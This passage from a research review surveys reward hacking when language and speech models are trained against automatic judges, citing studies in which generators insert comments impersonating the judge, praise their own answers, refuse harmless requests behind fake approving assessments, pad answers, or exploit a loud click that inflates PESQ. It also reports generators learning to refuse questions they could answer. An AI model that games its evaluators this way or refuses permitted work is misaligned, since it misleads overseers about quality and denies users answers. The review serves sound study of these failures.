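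The reference evaluator was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained generator's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each subject.

#### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know what the generator was learning at each stage, so they looked only at new credit. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is then

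$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

The rate is the share of new credits that all three panel members reject. Requiring all three to reject a criterion makes the measure conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Larger generators, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, didn't help. When they were trained with the weak medical judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

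A rise in the rate of false credits is better evidence of hacking than the level of the rate, because a judge that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will wrongly credit some of them at every check, whether or not the generator has learned anything. But the rate is a share of all credited improvements, so it also rises if the generator makes fewer real improvements while the number of false credits stays the same.

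Training against the weak judge improved the generator for a while. The panel's average score on medical questions rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, a public medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the same generator rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. When trained against the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The weak judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of the run, so a developer watching it would have seen no reason to stop.

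#### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four main runs and sorted them by the kind of mistake the judge had made.

- In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. A criterion might ask for a drug's dose and its side effects, for example, and the answer gives only the dose.
- In 35%, it treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a recommendation without the explanation that the criterion required.
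- In 29%, it matched too loosely, accepting a related concept in place of the right one or a general discussion of the topic in place of a specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistakes occurred in almost the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from the general difficulty of checking rubrics, not from the quirks of one model. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 described each mistake and a smaller version of it assigned the categories, so some of the similarity could come from the classifier.

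Some of the 15% to 28% found with the strong training judge could be disagreement between equally good judges. On a separate set of about 3,200 human expert judgements per subject, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies failures. The strong training judge scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak judge scored 76 and 75. However, the experts judged answers from older GPT-4 models, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the judges assess answers that a generator has optimised.

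#### A steeper fall on unfamiliar questions

Yang and colleagues found a larger decline under the same weak judge. They mainly propose a remedy that randomly drops criteria during training, but they also ran the standard method as a baseline. They trained a generator with 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics and tested it on different questions with different rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the reference judge.

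In the medical run, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240, then fell to an average of 28.2% between steps 400 and 600. The training judge's score on the same answers rose to 72%, and the gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 points. The reference score fell much further in the science run, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Late in the run, the training judge's scores on the training questions averaged 98% for medicine and 95% for science. Without a second judge, the training would have looked like a near-perfect success.

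When the judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted 88% of the criteria, and the reference judge rejected nearly half of those. Only 2.5% of all the criteria were rejected by the training judge but accepted by the reference judge.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference judge's scores could fall without a loss of quality if its errors changed along with the generator, so they also read the outputs. Late in training, the science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit. Quality therefore probably did fall, though some marks may have been lost because answers were cut off.

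Generators with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters declined in the same way. However, each baseline was run only once, and both research teams were based at Scale AI and used the same weak judge and rubric collection. The two studies therefore do not independently confirm that rubric training fails in general.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer, because a rubric lists only some of what makes an answer good. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the final answers of the medical generator trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained generator, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it didn't.

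The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded including things. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded, which nobody can do. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

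The reversal is striking, but the instructions for judging without a rubric favoured short answers. The judges had to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none, and the scale for factual correctness counted false claims regardless of length. The longer answers contained more false claims mainly because they made more claims. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of their claims that were false did not tend to be higher (−0.01). A patient might well prefer the shorter answer too, but only models made these comparisons.

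The size of the effect depended on the rubric and the judge. On HealthBench questions, where the rubrics give avoidance criteria 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. In ratings by GPT-5.4 alone, the overall score in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. A stronger judge therefore reduced the harm from an incomplete rubric but did not add the missing criteria.

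### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues tested whether reasoning before grading makes a small judge safer. Their reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as a strong training judge. It graded about 164,000 answers, and judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, which they learned to do by imitating the reference judge's reasoning and then practiced further with reinforcement learning.

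Every generator trained with a judge that scored straight away eventually hacked it. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent the decline.

Training with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to have the opposite result. The generators again earned nearly full marks from the training judge, but the reference judge's marks also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

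That sudden improvement came from the invented-policy refusals mentioned earlier. A generator based on Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless requests, added text that made the answer appear to have ended, then added what looked like an independent assessment praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its outputs and found this pattern in all of them. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times, adding rules against the pattern, but the judge still rated these outputs highly.

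The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing questions, the generator scored 89.6%, ahead of much more capable models such as Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3, which scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder general questions, the generator scored only 39.1%.

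A second generator, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions. Its outputs added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine. Two other generators from the Qwen family, trained with the single-answer judges, did not find such an effective strategy and scored lower on the benchmark.

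#### Agreement on a static test

Before training any generators, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 existing answers, using a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Developers normally choose a judge this way, but the results gave almost no indication of what would happen when generators were trained against these judges.

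| Training judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on final scores | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
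| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table still led to hacking. The two reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the generators trained with them ended up with very different reference scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found weak evidence that critics with equal test error are equally robust to optimisation, but their critics were all reward models of the same design. The result does not seem to apply to judges that work in different ways.

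The table also gives reason to doubt that reasoning makes a judge robust. Reasoning judges that had not imitated the reference judge's reasoning failed in the usual way. Those that had imitated it may have learned the reference judge's blind spots along with its skill, so a generator that exploits the small judge would often exploit the large one too. That would explain the high reference scores even if the small judges were no more robust. Liu and colleagues instead take the high scores as a sign that detailed supervision makes judges more effective. Both explanations fit the data, but high scores for refusing to write an essay are weak evidence for the training method.

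### Planting a known flaw in the judge

An ordinary judge has many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which one a generator has exploited or when it began. Wang and colleagues, who used the bias formula from the theory section to describe rubric judges, therefore added one known flaw at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge marks the answer against the rubric and a second checks whether it contains a particular feature. The training score is the first judge's mark plus a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present.

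The researchers tested four features: particular words, a fixed output structure, phrases of blessing, and the generator's praise of its own answer. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter generator on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

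| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio early in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessings | None | – |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Medical | Fixed structure | None | – |

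The generator exploited six of the eight flaws. It learned to add blessings to medical answers within 68 steps but never learned to add them in the instruction-following task, although the bonus was the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that blessings were too rare in that task for the generator to discover the bonus, and that the fixed structure was too rare in medical answers. They add that the generator might have found both with longer training. A test in which the generator doesn't exploit a flaw therefore doesn't show that the flaw is harmless.

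The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues think this is because ordinary training reinforces a feature that tends to accompany good answers, so the generator uses it more often and receives the bonus sooner. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from six runs with one generator.

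The exploit then spread faster when it was easier to produce. In most runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset, but the fixed structure spread much more slowly. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained generator managed the fixed structure 66% of the time and the other three features at least 95% of the time. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference to how fast the exploit spread.

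Hacking reduced what the generator gained from training and sometimes left it worse than before. Ordinary training on medical questions raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and with a bonus for blessings, to 43.2. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, all three generators trained with a bonus did worse than the untrained one.

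Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, often didn't show the damage. The generator that had learned to praise its own answers to instructions scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after ordinary training, even though its IFBench score was almost 10 points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge happened to favor the habits the generator had learned.

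CHERRL has an important limit as a two-judge design, because its reference score comes from the first judge, whose mark is also part of the training score. If the generator exploits a flaw that this judge already had, both curves rise, so only the added flaw shows up as a gap between them.

### Errors that both judges share

The same limit applies, to some degree, whenever one model checks another. If each judge's average score is true quality plus its own bias, the gap between the two judges is

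$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ref}}] = \mathbb{E}[b_{\text{train}} - b_{\text{ref}}]$$

The gap between the two judges' scores can reveal hacking because quality raises both scores and therefore cancels out. Any bias the judges share also cancels out, so a generator that exploits a shared bias makes both curves rise, just as real improvement would. Liu and colleagues discovered their exploit only by reading the outputs.

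The judges are likely to share biases, because language models learn from much of the same text and some learn directly from each other's output. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human judgement. Mahmoud and colleagues chose a panel of judges from three companies to reduce the problem, but do not rule out errors that all the judges share.

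The reference judge can also make errors of its own. If it marks down a style that training happens to encourage, its scores will fall without any loss of quality. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much can depend on the choice of checker. One part of the study used answers that a model had written to score highly on 45 automatically generated rubrics. Each question demanded a conclusion that the supplied evidence could not support, and a second model checked whether the answer had made an unsupported claim anyway.

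Three configurations of the checking model gave successful exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% on the same rubrics, answers and scores. The second and third configurations flagged all 15 answers that the first had flagged. Qin and colleagues do not count this agreement as independent confirmation, because all three configurations used the same written list of permitted and prohibited claims.

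## Text experiments that check the judge against known answers

A stronger judge may share the training judge's errors, but a program that compares a final number with a stored answer does not, because tone, length and self-praise have no effect on its result. Experimenters can train a generator against a judge that has no access to the answer key, then use the key to mark the same answers. If the judge's pass rate rises and accuracy doesn't, the generator has learned to satisfy the judge.

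Tasks with known answers don't need a judge in practice, but they stand in for tasks without an answer key, where a gap between score and quality would be much harder to see. In an early example, *RLSR* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters scored its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. The researchers tried several judging prompts, some of them written to prevent reward hacking, but the model's scores eventually diverged from those of a program that checked the arithmetic.

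Such programs also make mistakes, mostly in reading the answers. Wang examined 300 answers that a judge had accepted and a program had marked wrong, taken from runs in which the answer format had drifted. The program had misread 5.7% of them, far too few to explain the gaps in these experiments.

### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou used one model, Qwen3-4B, as both generator and judge. In each training round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, then scored every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used DPO to train the model towards the accepted ones. Zhou switched off the generator's usual step-by-step reasoning and required it to return only a final answer and a trace of its working.

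On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The final pass rate exceeded accuracy by 74 points, and the formula in the theory section allows a gap of at most 79 points for a generator this weak.

The model judged itself, so the pass rate might have risen only because training made the judge more lenient. Zhou tested this by having the original model mark the answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training had tidy working but faulty arithmetic, and were shorter on average than those it had accepted before.

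In a control run, Zhou kept the method and the questions but chose the preferred answers with the answer key. The judge's overstatement then changed by less than one point, so DPO alone doesn't cause it. But even with the answer key, accuracy rose by only three points, so using the judge instead can't have prevented much improvement.

The effect was less regular with other models. When Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two, although the runs differed only in their random seed. A developer who tried such a pipeline once could easily have seen no rise. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker effect throughout. As a judge, it initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B.

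### How much depends on the answer format

The gap nearly disappeared when the generator could reason in writing, and disappeared completely on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions.

| Generator and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
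| 4B, restricted answers | 21% | 79 points | 74 points | 91% |
| 8B, restricted answers | 32% | 68 points | 62 points | 93% |
| 4B, written reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points | 54% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 89% | 11 points | −4 points | – |

On TruthfulQA, the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. In a single run with written reasoning, it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The gap there was small mainly because the generator gave few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

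Zhou argues that the restricted format stands in for a generator working at the limit of its ability. It lowers accuracy, and so raises the maximum possible gap, while keeping the task the same. But these problems are not hard for the model, which solves 93% of them when it can reason first. A truly hard problem would also be hard for the judge, which should make errors easier to hide, but it would come with a full written solution, which would give the judge more to check. The restricted experiment can't show which of these effects matters more.

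Other evidence suggests that written reasoning doesn't remove the problem. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason freely about 120 recent programming problems, write 16 programs for each and judge them itself, with hidden tests as the answer key. The experiment used best-of-n selection without any training. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points above the true success rate. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. When the model can't solve a problem, all 16 programs are wrong, and drawing more only makes it more likely that the judge will accept one.

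In Wang's GRPO runs against frozen judges, generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters wrote full solutions to GSM8K problems. The outcome depended heavily on the judge. With a judge of 1 billion parameters, the smaller generator's pass rate rose from 62% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With the most accurate judge, at 7 billion parameters, the larger generator's pass rate rose from 66% to 78% while its accuracy stayed at 61%. This judge accepted a solution in which the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. All of the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, so the experiment shows only that a full solution is not enough to keep a judge from being fooled if the judge doesn't work through it.

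Wang also describes how a rise in accuracy, measured against an answer key, can be mistaken for learning. The accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 settings, in one case from 50% to 72%. But accuracy barely changed when the generator gave its most likely answer to each test question. In the four settings that Wang checked closely, training had mostly made the random samples more like the answer the generator already favoured. Training against the answer key had the same effect early on.

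### Accuracy that rises and then collapses

Accuracy never improved much in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a generator with far more room to improve. It was the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and solved about 30% of GSM8K problems. The training score was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the generator's answer was correct. In the main experiment, the judge was the generator itself, with its current weights.

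Accuracy quickly passed 90% and stayed close to that of control runs trained with the answer key. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the training score kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with little connection to the problem. Many repeated the final answer or included claims such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts suspect that such phrases exploit a tendency in the judge to agree with whatever it reads.

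Accuracy also peaked and then declined with two of the frozen judges tested, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so this failure does not require a judge that changes along with the generator. High accuracy does not give lasting protection either, because the possible gap between pass rate and accuracy widens again as soon as accuracy starts to fall.

A much larger model showed the same pattern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in a selective American school competition. The generator reasoned in private, then wrote a solution, which a smaller frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, marked eight times. The paper mainly studies debate, in which the same model also learns to argue against its own solutions, but the baseline used the judge alone.

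In the baseline runs, accuracy on new problems peaked at about 73% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The generator had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The generator also claimed that some problems were flawed. The judge could reason in writing, but its assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

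| Experiment | Accuracy before training | Trained against the answer key | Trained against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, 4B generator, restricted answers | 21% | Up 3 points | No change |
| Wang, 1.5B generator, 7B judge | 61% | Up 5 points | No lasting change |
| Rentschler and Roberts | About 30% | Above 90% | Above 90%, then a collapse |
| Kenton and colleagues | Just under 67% | 77% at its peak | 73% at its peak, then a decline |

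Training against a judge raised accuracy only where training against the answer key also produced a large gain. This is probably because an imperfect judge still gives correct solutions higher scores on average, so training against it can produce improvements the generator is capable of. Once most solutions in a group are correct, the differences between their scores come mainly from the judge's errors, and the generator starts learning from those errors instead.

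### Learning when to say "I don't know"

All of these failures began with wrong answers that a judge accepted. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) also studied the opposite error, in which a judge rejects right answers. In 814 training runs, generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" always earned 0.5, so answering earned more on average only if the judge was more likely than not to accept. Each run trained the generator with GRPO on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

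The judges were open models of about the same size as the generators, and each gave a probability that the answer was correct. With a cutoff of 50%, the main judge accepted 70% to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and its generators learned to answer almost everything. Yue and Vance therefore also ran stricter versions. The strictest, with a cutoff of 98%, accepted only 35% of the untrained generator's answers. It rejected many that the judge scored as almost certainly correct, such as "Rome" for the capital of the Roman Republic, which scored 96%.

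#### Errors about single answers

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the effect was mostly limited to that question. On the training questions, judges accepted their own generator's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the generators' errors on the training questions, because the generators had memorised which wrong answers it accepted. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36% of their errors, as expected by chance. These results depend on a KL penalty. In two runs without the penalty, training against a lenient judge reduced a Llama generator's accuracy on new questions from 75% to 39%.

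Little of a critic's correct knowledge carried over to new questions either. Generators trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained generator was when it sampled 32 answers to each and abstained where the answers agreed least. Using a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, barely changed this result. The knowledge of these critics led to about one extra corrected answer per hundred new questions.

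#### Twelve answers about former capitals

The judge's wrong rejections of a few answers led the generator to refuse many similar questions. The Llama generator correctly answered 12 of the 17 training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, but the strict judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. Yue and Vance tested the trained generator on 187 other former capitals that it had known before training, and it refused to name 98% of them, compared with 1% of the capitals of present-day states.

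When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the generator gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not erased the answers. The generator had also become more extreme than its judge, refusing 95% of the former capitals that the judge would have accepted.

Strictness alone explains part of this loss. When Yue and Vance graded with the answer key but rejected correct answers at random until generators abstained equally often, Llama refused about half of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 answers, they copied a more lenient judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only its verdicts on those 12. This grader accepted about as many answers as the key did. Llama refused 5% of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Each figure is an average of three runs,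 and Llama refused more capitals in every run with the 12 rejected than in any run with them accepted.

With a stricter grader, partial rejection was enough to increase refusals. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when the grader rejected none of the 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected them all. The Qwen generator's refusals also rose, but less steeply, from 15% to 41% to 76%.

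As with the capitals, when new questions asked which country a place is in, generators trained with strict judges refused many answers they had been sure of. Llama refused 83% of these answers after training with strict judges, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

Errors in the answer key could cause similar damage. On NQ-open, a set of questions with short reference answers, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that Claude Sonnet judged correct in a separate check, often because a valid answer used different words. These errors occurred on all kinds of question, and the generators learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and ended up with a slightly lower score than before training. In four of six Qwen runs, the model answered "I don't know" to every question.

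### A key made from the generator's own answers

A critic may not need any knowledge if its knowledge hardly transfers to new questions. Yue and Vance tested this without labels or a judge by sampling 32 answers to each training question from the untrained generator. If at least 20 agreed, that majority answer became the answer key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

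Across six combinations of generator and question set, these runs scored on average 0.2 points below runs trained with the real key, on a 100-point scale. They also kept most of the former capitals, refusing 9% with Qwen and 11% with Llama. The method did worse on TriviaQA with Qwen, which often gave the same wrong answer to a question, and scored 3.4 points below training with the real key. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 fixed this, but choosing the cutoff requires some labelled questions.

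It matters that the key was fixed before training, because a generator can change the result of a vote among its current answers but not one counted earlier. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a generator trained on science problems and rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its current answers. By step 846 it was answering "0" to every problem and getting full marks because all its answers agreed. In both of the examples given, the correct result appeared in its working just before the zero. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) also rewarded agreement among a generator's answers. At first the generator performed as well as one trained with correct answers, but its performance could later collapse as it learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones.

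### Exploited acceptances and generalised rejections

When a generator exploits a judge's false acceptances, the judge's pass rate diverges from accuracy, and a small set of questions with known answers is enough to reveal the gap. The same check can miss rejections that the generator has generalised. Generators trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and those trained with equally strict random rejections refused about 26.6. The totals are similar, but with the strict judges the losses were concentrated in a few categories, which Yue and Vance found only by counting refusals separately for each kind of question.

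The studies seem to disagree about whether false acceptances spread to new questions. In Yue and Vance's runs, they were confined to the training questions, while Zhou's generator also fooled the judge on new ones. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the generator's performance on new problems fell more under the answer key than under the judge. They conclude that convincing a judge generalises more easily than mathematical skill, perhaps because the same trick works on every question.

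The form of the answers probably explains the difference. A generator can add confident phrasing or a fake verdict to any written solution, but a two-word answer to a trivia question has no style to reuse. Yue and Vance saw this in their own experiments, where long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs when a grader accepted wrong answers for being long. They also directly tested whether false rejections spread more than false acceptances because they are easier to predict, and found no clear difference. The spread depended on whether the generator could recognise a pattern, either in the question or in its own answer.

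How far these results extend to essays, advice or conversation is uncertain. Except for Kenton and colleagues, who had a large commercial model, one or two researchers ran each of the main experiments, using generators of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Every task had a short answer or a program that a computer could check. Yue and Vance tried to set up a more open-ended test, using harmless and harmful requests that a model could refuse. They found that the judges' mistaken rejections didn't cluster in any category of request, which left no pattern for a generator to learn, and they did not train one.

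## Listening tests of speech and music systems trained on automatic scores

The quality of a recording depends largely on how it sounds to people, so researchers treat listeners as the reference evaluator. In a listening test, people hear unlabelled recordings in random order and either rate each one or choose the better of two. Because listeners can't score every output during training, developers train on an automatic score and hold a listening test at the end, if they hold one at all.

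Researchers use automatic quality scores to train speech enhancement systems, which remove noise and echo from recordings, as well as text-to-speech systems and music generators. The best-known score, PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), is a fixed algorithm designed to predict how listeners would rate telephone speech. It matches the processed recording to the clean original in loudness and timing, converts both into an approximation of what the ear picks up, adds up the differences and turns the total into a predicted mean opinion score (MOS), the average listener rating. The International Telecommunication Union standardised PESQ in 2001 and has since replaced it with POLQA, but PESQ is still the usual benchmark in speech enhancement research.

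MOS predictors such as UTMOS are learned models. So is a metric discriminator, a neural network that learns to reproduce the scores of another metric, usually PESQ. Developers use one to get a usable gradient, which the original PESQ algorithm lacks.

### A high PESQ score for speech that listeners disliked

In *The PESQetarian* (2024), de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration that a speech system can raise its score while sounding worse. They trained the same network, with about 30 million parameters, in three ways on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a standard collection of speech mixed with noise. The first version minimised the squared difference between its output and the clean waveform. The second, the "PESQetarian", maximised PESQ alone, using a version of the algorithm modified slightly so that it has a gradient. The third maximised both PESQ and distortion, to show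 what PESQ does not penalise.

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | Match to clean waveform (SI-SDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.4 dB |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 18.8 dB |
| Trained on PESQ alone | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | −19.8 dB |

The PESQetarian, a speech enhancement network trained to maximise the automatic quality score PESQ, reached 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art. Ten audio experts then rated five versions of each of ten test recordings from 0 to 100, including the clean original and the noisy input. They rated the output of a network trained on squared error above the noisy input and the PESQetarian's output below it, in last place. The PESQetarian had added high-pitched artefacts to the speech, and its output was unpleasant to listen to. The words were still recognisable, since a speech recogniser made about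 as many errors on this output as on the noisy input.

Some training runs would have ended differently. De Oliveira and colleagues note that the loopholes a network finds depend on the weights in its objective and on its random starting point.

#### The click

The network that maximised both PESQ and distortion learned to begin each recording with a very loud click. To measure the effect of the click alone, the researchers set the first sample of each noisy test file to 666 and left the rest unchanged. Samples in such files normally lie between −1 and 1. The average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard in June 2024, although the change removed no noise.

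The flaw is in PESQ's loudness-matching step, which estimates how loud a recording is from its power, the sum of its squared samples. Suppose a three-second clip contains 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05. Their squares add up to about 120, while the click adds 666², or about 443,600. This makes the power estimate thousands of times too high, so PESQ sets the recording's level wrongly and severely underestimates the noise in it. The click itself doesn't lower the score because PESQ analyses sound in short frames and fades each one in from zero, which multiplies the first sample by zero.

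After tracing the cause to the modified PESQ's code, the researchers replaced the sum of squares with a value based on the 85th percentile of the squared samples. A single extreme sample barely affects a percentile. The click had almost no effect on the repaired version, which still correlated with real PESQ at 0.97. But the PESQetarian had raised its score without the click, so at least one other loophole remained. Such flaws are harder to find in a learned predictor, whose errors are spread over millions of weights, than in PESQ, whose code developers can read.

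In a further experiment, the researchers adjusted every sample in six noisy recordings directly, without a network, following the gradient of the modified PESQ for 25,000 steps. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76 on average, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. In informal listening, the results sounded distorted, and some of the noise was louder than before.

### PESQ as one term among several

Developers rarely train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to losses that compare the output directly with the clean recording, which should prevent the worst distortions. In September 2026, the same Hamburg group tested this practice by comparing versions of two published enhancement systems with and without a PESQ term (De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*).

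The first system, SB-SGMSE+, is a diffusion model, which turns noisy speech into clean speech in a series of small steps. It uses the modified PESQ directly, and the researchers tested it with no PESQ term, a medium weight and a high one. The second, SEMamba, uses a metric discriminator $D$ that compares the clean spectrogram $x$ with the enhanced one $\hat{x}$. The discriminator and the generator minimise, on average over recordings,

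$$\mathcal{L}_D = \big(D(x,x) - 1\big)^2 + \big(D(x,\hat{x}) - q\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{metric}} = \big(D(x,\hat{x}) - 1\big)^2$$

where $q$ is the real PESQ score of the enhanced recording, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first loss teaches the discriminator to give full marks to a perfect copy and the PESQ score to anything else. The second pushes the generator towards outputs that the discriminator would give full marks. Both networks learn at the same time, so the discriminator keeps seeing the generator's latest outputs.

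The researchers trained all versions on VoiceBank-DEMAND and tested them on its 824 test recordings, which match the training data, and on 886 recordings from EARS-WHAM, a different collection with some heavier noise. Twelve audio experts then listened to pairs of unlabelled versions in a soundproof booth and chose the better one in each pair.

For SB-SGMSE+, PESQ and the listeners put the three versions in opposite orders, while SI-SDR agreed with the listeners:

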